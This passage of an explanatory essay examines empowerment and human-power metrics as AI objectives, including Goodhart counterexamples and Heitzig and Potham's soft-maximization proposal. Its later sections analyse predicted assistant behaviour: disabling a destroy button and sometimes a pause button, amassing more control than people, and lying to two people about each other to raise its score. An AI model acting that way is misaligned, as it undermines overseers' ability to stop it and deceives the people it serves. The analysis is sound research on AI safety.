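| A or B, for certain | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A only, for certain | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

An assistant that maximizes empowerment will give her the certain choice between A and B instead of the 80% chance at all three. This raises her measured control from 0.66 bits to 1 bit and her guaranteed success from 0.53 to 0.67. Her actual success falls from 0.80 to 0.67, which is exactly the guaranteed minimum. Effective empowerment gives the same ranking here, because with evenly spread goals her ordinary behavior already achieves the channel capacity. If she instead values mixtures of the three outcomes, with every mixture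 equally likely, the 80% option still gives her slightly more on average (0.53 against 0.50).

The conflict disappears if the assistant can make all three outcomes certain. Her empowerment is then 1.58 bits, and her guaranteed and actual success are both 1. As with Tarsney's results, the argument works best when the assistant can give a person nearly everything. An assistant that has to choose between more reliable outcomes and a wider range of them may make her worse off before it reaches that point.

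### When some goals are likelier than others

The guarantee also depends on goals being evenly spread. If she is equally likely to want each of the three outcomes, an 80% chance of getting whichever one she wants is much better for her than the certainty of A alone, with a success rate of 0.80 against 0.33. If she wants A 90% of the time, the certainty of A is better, at 0.90 against 0.80. Empowerment is higher with the 80% chance in both cases, because channel capacity doesn't depend on what she wants.

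Effective empowerment depends on her behavior, but this doesn't solve the problem. When she mostly wants A, she mostly aims at A, so her effective empowerment under the broad offer drops to about 0.19 bits, which is still more than the zero bits she has when A is guaranteed.

The person who mostly wants C fares much worse. If the assistant offers her only A or B, we can suppose that she tosses a coin whenever she wants C. Her choices are then evenly split between A and B, which gives her one bit of effective empowerment. With a real chance at C, she would aim for it most of the time and have only 0.19 bits. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would therefore take C away from her, cutting her success rate from 0.80 to 0.10. Her coin tosses have a large effect on the world, which raises her effective empowerment even though she gets nothing she wants from them.

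Ji and colleagues prove more generally that when some states matter more than others, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while its benefit to the agent is arbitrarily close to zero. The 2024 paper already addressed part of this problem, noting that its argument can work for other spreads of goals, but only with a correction term that favors the states people are more likely to want. Someone would have to say which states those are, so the spread of goals may be a hidden specification.

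An even spread also treats the values of neighboring states as unrelated, which they rarely are in real preferences. A thermostat with 1,000 settings between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees provides nearly 10 bits of empowerment if the room follows the dial exactly, while a switch between 15 and 21 degrees provides 1 bit. Most people would much rather have the switch. Ji and colleagues show that in worlds with continuous states, empowerment can grow without limit in this way while doing almost nothing for anyone whose preferences vary smoothly.

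Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapt the 2024 theorem to AI agents but treat the link between empowerment and average reward as a hypothesis to test. They point out that someone negotiating a salary may do better with one strong job offer than with several poor ones.

### Whether ignorance justifies an even spread

Defenders can reply that an assistant that doesn't know what a person wants has no reason to favor one goal over another, so it should assume a broad spread of goals. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a related formal result for an agent that practices skills before learning what its reward will be. If the skills maximize mutual information, their average behavior is the best starting point for the worst-case reward, under an objective that penalizes the agent for changing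 its behavior. The paper also proves that these skills generally don't include the best behavior for every possible reward, however many of them the agent learns.

The reply is reasonable for an assistant that meets a stranger or serves a large population with very different goals. It would justify preferring the 80% chance at A, B and C to the certainty of A alone. But not knowing what people want is a reason to average over their possible goals, and maximizing empowerment is only a rough substitute for that. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be wanted, the best arrangement is the 80% chance at each, but an empowerment maximizer rejects it for the certain choice between A and B.

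The assistant's ignorance of people's goals also doesn't determine what it should spread the possible goals over. If its model of the world divides outcome C into eight slightly different states but treats A and B as one state each, an even spread over states gives C 80% of the weight. Thorstad's Dreamland example raises the same problem for counting states. A good average also doesn't protect any particular person. If the assistant offers only A or B, the guarantee still holds even though the people who want C get nothing.

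Finally, an assistant soon learns about the person it is helping. If it has watched someone choose A nine times out of ten, an even spread over possible goals is no longer the best guess about what she will want next. The user studies and simulations by Du and colleagues suggest a similar limit: inferring the goal works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct, and empowerment helps when the list is long or wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant start with an even spread and update it as it observes the person. Adjusting how quickly it learns and forgets would move it gradually between pure empowerment and ordinary goal inference. Such an assistant would serve the person who mostly wants C much better, but it would no longer be goal-agnostic, and it could be wrong about her.

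## The rival view that channel capacity is only a proxy for control

Cannell's argument and the reward guarantee are both about people who know, at least roughly, what their actions will do. Channel capacity doesn't depend on whether people know this. Critics therefore expect an assistant that pushes capacity high enough to give people power they can't use.

Cannell called empowerment nearly immune to Goodhart's law in a discussion where another participant had doubted that it "particularly survives heavy optimization pressure", though they thought it seemed worth investigating. Cannell asked for an example of a concept that does survive. He added that empowerment is very simple and doesn't need a detailed model of the person, who can be treated as a black box that produces outputs. He meant this as a strength, but the critics' main counterexample depends on treating the person this way.

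The everyday idea of empowerment isn't precise enough to maximize either. The commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* who raised the brainwashing example had no idea how someone would spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle. He expected an AI to learn the concept from ordinary cases of people helping each other, which wouldn't tell it what to do in strange ones. He suggested that people write down a formula and train the AI on many worked examples of it. A formula gives an answer in every case, but channel capacity doesn't measure whether a person understands her options, which is part of the everyday idea of empowerment.

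### Ten switches and 1,024 futures

The commenter on the essay who proposed the scrambling device called the formula "fatally flawed". The device is a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would force her to sit in front of it. Everything would depend on what she did, but she would be unlikely to produce a universe she liked.

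Suppose the box has only ten switches, each either up or down, and each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings reliably produces a different future. Her empowerment is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, whether or not she knows which setting does what.

Suppose each future's value to her is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If she knows what every setting does, she can pick the best of the 1,024 futures, which has an average value of 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. If the wiring is scrambled and she can't decode it, she can do no better than choosing a setting at random, which gives an average value of 0.5.

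The two panels have equal empowerment, so an assistant would be indifferent between them. It would actively prefer the scrambled panel to a readable one that was slightly smaller or slightly less reliable:

| Panel | Empowerment (bits) | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labeled switches | 10 | 0.999 |
| Nine labeled switches | 9 | 0.998 |
| Ten labeled switches, each reversed by accident 1% of the time | 9.19 | 0.95 |
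| Ten scrambled switches | 10 | 0.5 |

Replacing nine labeled switches with ten scrambled ones raises her empowerment by one bit but cuts the value she can expect by about half. The assistant also has no reason to give her a list of which setting leads to which future. The list would raise the average value of the future she gets from 0.5 to 0.999, but her empowerment would stay at 10 bits.

The gap between channel capacity and real control rarely matters in ordinary life, because people understand most of the things they use. For example, a house with more working doors and light switches gives its owner more of both. In the counterexample, the person has the capacity without the understanding, which is how extremal Goodhart would look in this setting.

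The same critic pointed out that most ways of connecting different actions to different futures don't let a person decide the future according to her values. With ten switches, the number of possible one-to-one wirings between settings and futures has 2,640 digits. If ten yes-or-no features describe each future, such as whether it is warm or has forests, then each switch controls exactly one feature in only about 3.7 billion of those wirings. She could learn any of these by flipping one switch at a time, trying at most eleven settings. With a typical scrambled wiring, flipping one switch would tell her almost nothing about the others.

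Counting wirings doesn't show that an assistant would build a scrambled one. An assistant that learned from human devices might copy their layouts, or a designer could require them. But either would be an addition to the objective, because capacity alone doesn't favor any wiring over another.

### Why relabeling leaves the score unchanged

The problem comes from the definition of mutual information. Written out in full, it is:

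I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of an action x and an outcome y, and each term contains only probabilities. Swapping the names of two outcomes, or rewiring two buttons so that each does the other's job, reorders the terms but doesn't change the total. Channel capacity doesn't change either, because any pattern of button presses on the old panel has a counterpart on the new one.

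Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, state the rule for robots that teach themselves skills by maximizing the mutual information between a skill Z and a state S:

I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z), for any invertible f

A function is invertible if you can recover its input from its output. Stretching or shrinking the map of a room is invertible, so the objective doesn't reward a robot for traveling farther, and robots trained on it often learn skills that barely move them. Encryption is also invertible, because the intended recipient has to be able to recover the message. A cipher between a person and the world therefore doesn't reduce her empowerment, but a device that merged outcomes would. If pairs of settings on the ten-switch panel led to the same future, her empowerment would drop to 9 bits.

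*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes empowerment geometrically. It represents the likely futures after each action as a corner of a shape, and an assistant empowers a person by making the shape larger. Scrambling her controls changes which action leads to which corner but not the shape's size, so her empowerment by this measure stays the same.

Capacity is thus a count of distinguishable outcomes, adjusted for noise. In the comments on his essay, Cannell noted that we could compute it for an output channel that no agent controls and get the same result as if an agent controlled it. A row of coins connected to the ten switches would have 10 bits of empowerment by this calculation.

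The standard score also leaves out learning what one's actions do. Du and colleagues note that the usual definition applies actions "in an open-loop fashion, without feedback", so the whole sequence is fixed at the start, whatever is observed along the way. Suppose a person has a panel with one button for a lamp and one for a fan, and an indicator light shows which is which. Her empowerment is 1 bit if the wiring is already fixed. If the wiring will change at random before she presses anything, her empowerment beforehand is 0 bits, since no press she commits to in advance favors either outcome. The light changes neither score, so an assistant that maximized capacity would have no reason to install it, even though in both cases it would let her get what she wants every time instead of half the time.

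*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, 2026) treats the ability to adapt as a separate quantity from empowerment. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations change its actions, so an agent that always performs the same sequence of actions has none. Empowerment measures only how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. Someone facing an unfamiliar panel needs both abilities, and an objective that contains only empowerment doesn't protect her ability to learn.

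### When people want less power

The critic with the encryption box also objected that a person may want less power than the maximum, even if she understands her controls perfectly. She might want other people to have some, expect power to corrupt her values, or want to be sure she can't "destroy the sun with a typo". She might also have arranged the world exactly as she wants it and prefer that nobody, including her, be able to change it.

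The typo is a good test because avoiding it reduces empowerment so little. Suppose she has the ten labeled switches again, but one of the 1,024 futures is a disaster worth −1,000 to her. Its setting differs from that of her favorite future by one switch, and her hand slips on that switch one time in a thousand. The slips make her lose about 1 unit on average, which cancels the value of her favorite future. Any sensible person would rewire the dangerous setting so that it duplicates a harmless one. This leaves 1,023 distinct futures and reduces her empowerment by 0.0014 bits, so an assistant that maximizes her empowerment would undo the repair.

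Including slips in the calculation as noise wouldn't solve this. It would lower the score of a panel that is easy to use incorrectly, but a slip that destroyed the sun would count the same as one that turned on the wrong lamp.

Cannell replies to Steiner that using up power now may lead to other options later. That reply doesn't work here, because she wants the option gone for its own sake.

Zhao concluded that human empowerment "is not a safe target for optimization". He had almost begun a research project on it, but gave it up partly because people don't always want to be maximally empowered. He thought that even a carefully defined version would be unsafe to optimize, though he said he would be happy to be proven wrong. He and Cannell disagreed about the spacecraft-landing game, in which an assistant that gives empowerment too much weight keeps the craft hovering. Cannell thought this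 could be fixed by choosing the right weight, and that the game was too short to show anything about long-term plans. Zhao thought the need to choose a weight was the problem, because the appeal of empowerment was supposed to be that an AI could safely maximize it.

Cannell accepts part of the objection. He agrees that naively maximizing one person's empowerment could be "a tragic failure", and would rather have an AI empower humanity or agents in general. That would stop the AI from giving one person a panel that controls everybody's future. But he leaves open how to combine many people's empowerment into a single score, and says doing so may need an approximate solution to the problem of governance. Empowering humanity or agents in general also doesn't help someone who wants to remove a dangerous option that affects only her.

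Another commenter proposed that the AI offer people ways to empower themselves and let them decline. A person could then refuse a dangerous setting. But because the AI would put her decision ahead of her empowerment score, it would no longer be maximizing empowerment.

### The randomness ceiling on effective empowerment

Effective empowerment might seem to avoid some of these problems because it counts the actions that people actually tend to take. It has a flaw of its own. In the notation used before, where a is the person's action, s is her current state and s⁺ is a later one:

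I(a ; s⁺ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s⁺, s) ≤ H(a | s)

The first term is the uncertainty about what she will do, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we have seen the result. The second term can't be negative, so her effective empowerment in any situation can't exceed the randomness of her behavior there. If she always acts the same way in that situation, her effective empowerment is zero.

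The scrambled panel scores even better on effective empowerment, so an assistant that maximized this score would hide the labels. A woman who understands the labeled panel and wants one particular future will set the switches for it every time, so her effective empowerment is 0 bits, even though she gets 0.999 on average. A woman who can't read the scrambled panel chooses a setting at random, which gives her 10 bits of effective empowerment but an average of only 0.5.

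The result is less extreme if people's wishes vary. If a woman who reads the labels is equally likely to want any of the futures, she will also use all 1,024 settings equally often, and her effective empowerment will be 10 bits. Her understanding no longer lowers her score, but it doesn't raise it.

The ceiling also affects familiar cases, such as a driver who always brakes at a red light. Because she would press the pedal anyway, her choice at that moment carries no information about the future and adds nothing to the score, whether or not the brakes work. The full objective also counts later moments, so an assistant could still have a reason to maintain the brakes if a crash would make her later actions less effective. But the car stopping when she wants it to would not directly add to the score.

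*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses this ceiling to decide which text its assistant may complete. The method estimates the entropy of the writer's next words from a single sample, using a pretrained language model's probabilities in place of the writer's true ones. The estimate is 1 bit if the model gives a continuation a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if the probability is one in a thousand.

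This is a more cautious use of the measure than maximizing it. A low ceiling guarantees low effective empowerment, but a high ceiling doesn't show that effective empowerment is high, since random typing has a high ceiling too. The remaining weakness is that a predictable choice can still be important. If a patient always refuses a certain drug, completing the refusal for her is harmless only as long as the prediction is right.

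### High scores and highest scores

Steiner compared Cannell's proposal with AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to explain curiosity, art and fun through data compression. Data is compressible if a short description can reproduce it, as when a tune repeats a theme. On Steiner's reading, Schmidhuber thought that optimizing for surprising compressibility would be enough to produce what humans value. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell cites Schmidhuber's work when he explains fun as a form of empowerment.

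Steiner objects that music is compressible, but not optimally so. An AI that maximized surprising compressibility wouldn't write music, because it could do better than any song with a long string of digits that looked random until the AI revealed the short formula behind it. That string would go from incompressible to almost completely compressible in a moment, but hardly anyone would want to listen to it.

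He thinks social status and intelligence have the same relation to empowerment. They do give people more control than their opposites do, but people arrive at such examples by "taking the nice things that we want for other reasons" and then noticing that they are also empowering. To find out what an empowerment maximizer would produce, we would have to start from the formula and look for whatever scores highest. In the example of the ten switches, a readable panel scores well, but a scrambled panel can score higher.

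The comparison weakens one kind of evidence for Cannell's view. Healthy people have more options than sick people, and free people have more than prisoners. These cases show that the measure agrees with common sense in situations people have known, but not that it still does at the highest values, which a strong optimizer would try to reach.

Cannell's best answer appeals to evolution. When a different commenter worried that optimizing for one simple thing would cost people something valuable, he replied that hill climbing for reproductive success had produced all the complexity of human life. A simple objective can therefore have rich results. The commenter answered that hunger also explains much of human behavior, but that nobody could expect an admirably human result from giving people only that desire and vastly more power. Evolution also searches by making small changes to existing organisms,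 so the fact that it produced people who value music doesn't tell us whether a planner that could go straight to the highest score would keep any music.

### What the defenders' replies concede

To address the cryptocurrency password problem, Cannell proposes counting only likely actions and modeling the limits of a person's mind. These two measures affect the scrambled panel differently.

Counting only likely actions works for the password, because hardly anyone would type the right sequence by chance, so the money adds almost nothing to her score. It doesn't work for the panel, because a person who can't tell the settings apart might choose any of them. All 1,024 are about equally likely and each leads to a different future, so the score stays at 10 bits. Defenders who adopt this change also make the score depend on a person's habits instead of on what she could do, which introduces the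 randomness ceiling.

Modeling how well she can plan works better. Suppose she has time to work out what nine settings would do before she commits to one. She can then expect a future worth about 0.90, and with 99 settings she can expect 0.99. If the assistant counts only the settings whose consequences she can foresee, her score is 3.2 bits in the first case and 6.6 bits in the second. Nine labeled switches, at 9 bits, now score higher than ten scrambled ones. The assistant also has a reason to give her the manual, because her score rises when she can foresee what more settings would do.

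Adopting this repair means conceding the central point, because the assistant can no longer treat the person as a black box. It has to estimate what she understands, and it can be wrong. If it believes she can follow all 1,024 settings when she can follow none, it will credit her with 10 bits while she gets 0.5. Heitzig and Potham's alternative to channel capacity also models the person's limits, so it requires similar knowledge about her.

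If we instead calculate capacity from her own beliefs about the panel, false beliefs can inflate it. The result is correctly 0 bits if she thinks every setting is equally likely to lead to every future, but it is 10 bits if she confidently believes labels that are all wrong. An assistant using this version could raise her score by convincing her that she understood a panel she didn't.

A longer horizon helps in some cases. If many of the 1,024 futures would leave her dead or helpless, picking one of them by accident would reduce her later empowerment. An assistant that counted her later empowerment would therefore have a reason to explain the panel or disconnect those settings. Cannell similarly argues that landing safely in the landing game would also be the best plan for empowerment if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead. But a longer horizon protects only her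 later options. If all the futures left her equally powerful and differed only in how much she liked them, it would give the assistant no reason to help her choose.

Cannell's most general reply is that human values are complex and change over time, so any error in a model of them will grow. He argues that an AI that handles this uncertainty properly ends up with a very broad spread of possible values, and that maximizing empowerment is equivalent to doing well on average across that spread, at least for a wide class of values. The ten-switch example already uses a broad spread of values, since any future is as likely as any other to be the best. A person who can read the panel's labels averages 0.999 and a person who can't averages 0.5, yet both have 10 bits of empowerment. The equivalence could therefore hold only for a person who knows what all her actions do. An AI that maximized the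 average for the people it was helping would have to take into account whether they could read the labels.

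## The proposal for a better measure and gentler maximization

An assistant that has to estimate what a person understands could build that estimate into its measure of her power from the start. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose such a measure, which doesn't include any guess about what the person currently wants. They also recommend that the assistant favor actions that score well without always taking the one that scores best. In August 2026 they revised the measure and derived most of it from axioms. They agree with Cannell that the objective should contain nobody's goals, but they share his critics' view that an AI shouldn't maximize channel capacity.

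### The chance of reaching a goal

In this proposal a goal is a condition that the world could satisfy, such as the lamp being on. The assistant doesn't try to work out which goal a person has, but it does need a model of what she would do if she had each one. From that and a model of the world, it calculates how likely she would be to reach the goal, which we can call q. If the condition already holds, q is 1. Otherwise:

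q(now) = γ × average of q(one step later)

The average covers everything that might happen next, given how she, other people and the assistant are likely to behave. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so delays lower q. If she is certain to reach the goal in three steps, q is about 0.97 at γ = 0.99. The axioms allow other formulas here, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one for practical reasons.

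The model of the person can include her mistakes. In the 2025 version, she acts partly from habit and social norms and partly by deliberate, Boltzmann-rational choice. She also expects the assistant to do the worst thing that its commitments still allow. Heitzig and Potham assume this because it gives the assistant a reason to tell people in advance how it will respond to them. They don't claim that people are this suspicious.

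Her beliefs affect what she does, but the assistant uses its own model of the world to predict the results. Confidence in false labels therefore no longer raises her score, as it did when capacity was calculated from her own beliefs. Someone who trusts ten wrong labels will set the switches wrongly and miss her goal, so the assistant gains nothing by convincing her that she understands the panel.

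### From many goals to one number

A person's power, W, combines her chances of reaching every goal that she might have:

W = log₂ Σ q(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals g, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. If she can reach any one of k goals with certainty, W is log₂ k bits, the same as channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham favor ζ = 2, which gives unreliable options less weight. A goal she would reach half the time then adds 0.25 to the sum instead of 0.5.

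Heitzig and Potham prove that seven axioms lead to this formula. Four of them together require a sum, in which each chance goes through the same function before we add it to the others:

- **Neutrality:** power depends on the chances and not on which goals they belong to.
- **Monotonicity:** power rises continuously with each chance.
- **Independence:** a goal that she is equally likely to reach in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives her more power.
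- **Unreachable goals:** adding a goal that she can't reach changes nothing.

Under a fifth axiom, reliability preference, her power increases when some chance of success moves from a goal she is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach, so the function must curve upward. Delay invariance then requires the ranking of situations to stay the same when every chance shrinks by the same factor, and only a function of the form q^ζ meets this requirement.

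The logarithm comes from the last axiom, composition additivity. Suppose a person makes two unrelated choices, one among 4 outcomes and the other among 8, so she can bring about 32 combinations. Under the axiom, her power over both choices must equal the sum of her power over each. The chance of reaching two unrelated goals is the product of the separate chances, so the sums multiply as well. A logarithm turns this multiplication into addition: log₂(4 × 8) = 2 + 3.

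The preference for reliability can lead an assistant to lower a person's average success. In an earlier example, an assistant could give a person either an 80% chance of whichever of three outcomes she wanted or a certain choice between A and B. At ζ = 2, these options give her 0.94 bits and 1 bit, so the assistant would still take outcome C away from her. At ζ = 1, the sum would be her average success multiplied by the number of goals, and the 80% option would win by 1.26 bits to 1. The ranking reverses when ζ reaches about 1.8.

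Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores across people and over time in a way that gives most weight to the people with least power and favors power that is steady and certain. With the 2025 settings, if two people each have one bit of power and one loses hers, no gain for the other can make up for it.

### What happens to the scrambled panel

The new measure is closely related to channel capacity when people know exactly what their actions do. The earlier lower bound on a fully rational person's success is the simplest case: with ζ = 1 and no discounting, her W is at least as large as her channel capacity. For the same kind of single choice and any ζ of 1 or more, Heitzig and Potham prove that:

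W ≥ max [ I(X;Y) − (ζ − 1) H(Y|X) ]

As in channel capacity, X is her action, Y is the outcome, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose X. The extra term penalizes noise. For the two-button panel on which each button produces the other's outcome 10% of the time, capacity is 0.53 bits, while W is 0.85 bits at ζ = 1 and 0.70 bits at ζ = 2.

The inequality can fail for a person who makes mistakes or doesn't know what her actions do, because these limits affect W but not capacity. The encryption box is the extreme case. With ten scrambled switches, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting whichever future she wants. Squaring that chance and summing over all 1,024 futures gives 1/1,024, which means she has −10 bits of power.

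| Panel | Channel capacity (bits) | W at ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labeled switches | 10 | 10 |
| Ten labeled switches, each reversed by accident 1% of the time | 9.19 | 9.71 |
| Nine labeled switches | 9 | 9 |
| Ten scrambled switches, after she learns what nine settings do | 10 | 3.2 |
| Ten scrambled switches | 10 | −10 |

An assistant using W would therefore choose nine labeled switches over ten scrambled ones, and it would have a reason to give her the manual. (Heitzig and Potham also require her present situation to satisfy at least one possible goal, which stops W from falling below zero. The scrambled panel then scores just above zero and still comes last.)

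This deals with the critics' main counterexample if the assistant is right about what she understands, but other objections remain. A future she would hate still counts as one more goal she can reach, so the assistant would keep that setting unless the future also left her powerless.

The measure also doesn't protect the woman who wants to settle in one of three rooms. A goal counts as reached as soon as its condition holds, whether or not she can stay. If her possible goals are to be in each room or at the junction, she has 0 bits of power when the assistant leaves her in her room, but nearly 2 bits at every step if it keeps fetching her back (with γ = 0.99). We could add goals such as still being in the room tonight, but they would have to be weighed against all the others.

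### Why the assistant should not always take the best-scoring action

Heitzig and Potham don't rely on the measure being right. They propose soft maximization, in which the assistant chooses better-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the best:

chance of choosing action a ∝ 2^(β × Q(a))

Q(a) is the long-term human power, in bits, that the assistant expects after action a. The assistant chooses its actions by the same Boltzmann rule as the person, and a higher β means more optimization pressure. At β = 5, the value Heitzig and Potham used in a 2025 simulation, one extra bit makes an action 32 times as likely.

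One reason not to maximize fully is that the assistant's model of the world may be wrong. The other is that, as Heitzig and Potham write, their metrics "will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects of 'power'", and full maximization might sacrifice whatever the metrics miss.

They cite *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which analyzes this kind of failure mathematically. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, but her robot's objective includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every feature left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible value.

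One of their examples is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward the system only for revenue and engagement. Overall value rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being. For an assistant that maximizes W, the neglected features would be any parts of real control that W leaves out.

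The case for soft maximization therefore accepts that Goodhart's law applies to the new measure. According to the abstract of a talk by Heitzig, reproduced by Lummis (2025) in *GSAI Seminar October 2025*, an agent that fully maximized the measure would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and its definition of power. These are two of the places where a proxy can fail. The abstract still recommends soft maximization because the model may contain errors and the definition may leave something out.

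How much protection does soft maximization give? Suppose an assistant has 1,000 good actions with equal scores and one harmful action that it wrongly scores higher. The chance that it chooses the harmful one depends on β and on the size of the error:

| β | Harmful action scores 1 bit too high | Harmful action scores 3 bits too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 97% |
| 10 | 51% | over 99.9% |

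Here "too high" means above the score of the good actions. Soft maximization works well when the errors are small and harmful actions are rare, but a large error can still make a harmful action likely. Even a 3.1% risk becomes serious when the same choice recurs. After 100 such choices, the assistant has about a 96% chance of having taken the harmful action at least once.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, provide some theoretical support for limiting optimization pressure. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI that fully maximizes a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, even where random behavior would be harmless. They then consider an agent that balances its objective against staying close to a default behavior, which leads to an exponential rule much like Heitzig and Potham's. Even if designers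 can give this agent very little information about what they value, some proxy and some level of pressure will make it do better than any policy chosen without information, as long as the best of those uninformed policies don't all turn out equally well.

The theorem doesn't show that every proxy has a right level of pressure, or how to find it. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the designers' values already imply. W depends directly on a model of the environment, so their results apply to W only by analogy. Their default policies are the best an agent could choose without information, while Heitzig and Potham's assistant chooses at random among all its available actions when β is zero.

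Random choices can be dangerous when an assistant already controls a great deal. Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe an assistant that opens a series of boxes full of switches and gives a person the ones she can use. Suppose some switches would destroy the world, and these become more common from box to box. An assistant that maximizes softly will sometimes flip one by mistake. A lower β should make it stop opening boxes sooner, but also makes it more likely to open another by accident. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant could plan as if it were more error-prone than it is, using a low β to evaluate its options and a higher one to choose among them.

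### Asking twice and keeping promises

Heitzig and Potham use small examples to predict how their assistant would behave. In one from 2025, the assistant can do task A or task B but doesn't know which the person wants. If it promises to do A when she presses one button and B when she presses the other, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If it just does A, she has 0 bits. If it gives her two buttons without telling her what they do, she has to guess, and has −1 bit at ζ = 2. The assistant would therefore label the buttons and keep its promise. For similar reasons, it would limit how many options it offers someone who chooses unreliably.

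The assistant would also check whether she meant what she said. Suppose she gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. The assistant can obey at once or wait until she has given the same order several times in a row, starting again whenever the orders don't match. Obeying at once gives q = 0.891 for whichever task she wants. Requiring two matching orders raises q to 0.964, because she would have to make the same mistake twice to get the wrong task. Requiring three lowers it slightly to 0.958, because the extra delay reduces q more than the extra accuracy increases it. The assistant therefore asks for one confirmation and then obeys.

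The exact number depends on details of the model. The 2025 version discounts delays slightly differently, and with the same error rate and discount factor the assistant asks for two confirmations. Both calculations assume that the assistant's objective includes only her present power. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant whose objective also included her future power to ask more often, because she keeps her choice while it waits. This is a milder form of the problem with the assistant that hovers instead of landing. But it can't wait forever, because then she would have no chance of reaching either goal.

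### Pause buttons and destroy buttons

The assistant is more likely to let a person switch it off if she can switch it back on. Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button gives the person more options, but she loses the assistant's help while it is paused, and permanently if she destroys it. For most settings of the model, the assistant leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

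In 2025, Heitzig and Potham calculated this for a person who can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the assistant's help. If the assistant expects a 1% chance at every step that she will press each working button, it will disable the destroy button however many goals she could reach alone. It will also disable the pause button if she could reach only about one goal alone. If the chance of her pressing the destroy button is only 0.1%, the assistant will leave both buttons working if she could reach at least 92 goals alone. It therefore leaves the destroy button working only when she is unlikely to press it and would lose little without the assistant.

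This is better than an AI that resists every interruption, but it depends on the assistant judging its own usefulness correctly. An assistant that greatly overestimated its usefulness would disable the destroy button when people had good reason to use it, and might disable the pause button too.

Heitzig and Potham suggest having the assistant assume a small chance that it will break down or become corrupted. Planning for a breakdown should discourage it from making people depend on it too much, and planning for corruption might give it a reason to leave people a way to stop it. Designers would have to decide how likely corruption is.

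The assistant could also become more powerful than the people it serves without trying to. In the box example, suppose people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The assistant gives away the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would delay opening the next box. It ends up with more switches than the person. If it had to flip its own switches to reach the next box, it would do that too. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem when the person's own power keeps growing.

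### When false beliefs raise the score

Heitzig and Potham also predict that their assistant might deceive people about one another. In the 2025 paper they give an example with two rational people, each of whom has one goal and must either cooperate or defect. These are their chances of success:

| Choices | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
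| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by defecting if the other cooperates, and by cooperating if the other defects. When both have correct beliefs and act on them, one defects and succeeds for certain, while the other cooperates and has only a 1/3 chance. The assistant can do better by making each of them believe that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and each has a 3/4 chance of success but believes it is only 1/3.

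The lie raises their average success from 2/3 to 3/4 and makes their chances equal, which the assistant's objective also rewards. Heitzig and Potham say that the higher total might justify the manipulation. But neither person gets the better result on purpose, because each has misjudged the situation. The assistant could make things go badly for both with a different lie. W measures how often people reach their goals, so it doesn't distinguish success they understand from success the assistant arranges by misleading them.

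To discourage such lies, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between people's beliefs about each other's behavior and the assistant's own predictions. This would address that particular problem, but someone had to notice it first, and designers would still have to decide how to weigh honesty against power. Soft maximization is meant to address omissions that nobody has noticed yet.

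### Convenient models of people

The proposal depends on the assistant's model of the world, especially of human behavior. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training, or in the choice of possible goals, could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking". An assistant can get a higher score by helping people understand what they are doing, but also by overestimating how much they already understand. If it wrongly believed that someone could read the scrambled panel, its estimate of her power would rise from −10 bits to 10 bits, and soft maximization offers little protection against an error that large.

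The model also has to predict the behavior of people whom the assistant is influencing. If the model predicts that someone can't handle a choice, and the assistant never offers it to her, she won't get the practice that might have proved the prediction wrong.

Heitzig and Potham conclude that their approach might be safer than maximizing an ordinary reward, but they don't claim to have shown that it is safe. They consider it most important that independent researchers red-team it, deliberately looking for ways to make it fail. They want the tests to cover the entire system, including how it learns its world model, how finely that model divides up the world and which goals it counts.

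## Whether leaving out the goal leaves nothing to misspecify

Before the assistant helps anyone, its designers decide, directly or through training, how finely a model divides up the world and which goals it counts. These choices bear on the original case for empowerment, which was that an objective with no goal in it contains nothing that could be wrong. Designers of such an objective don't have to decide what a person wants, but they do have to decide what counts as an effect, an action, a person and a reasonable time to wait.

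### Choices inside the formula

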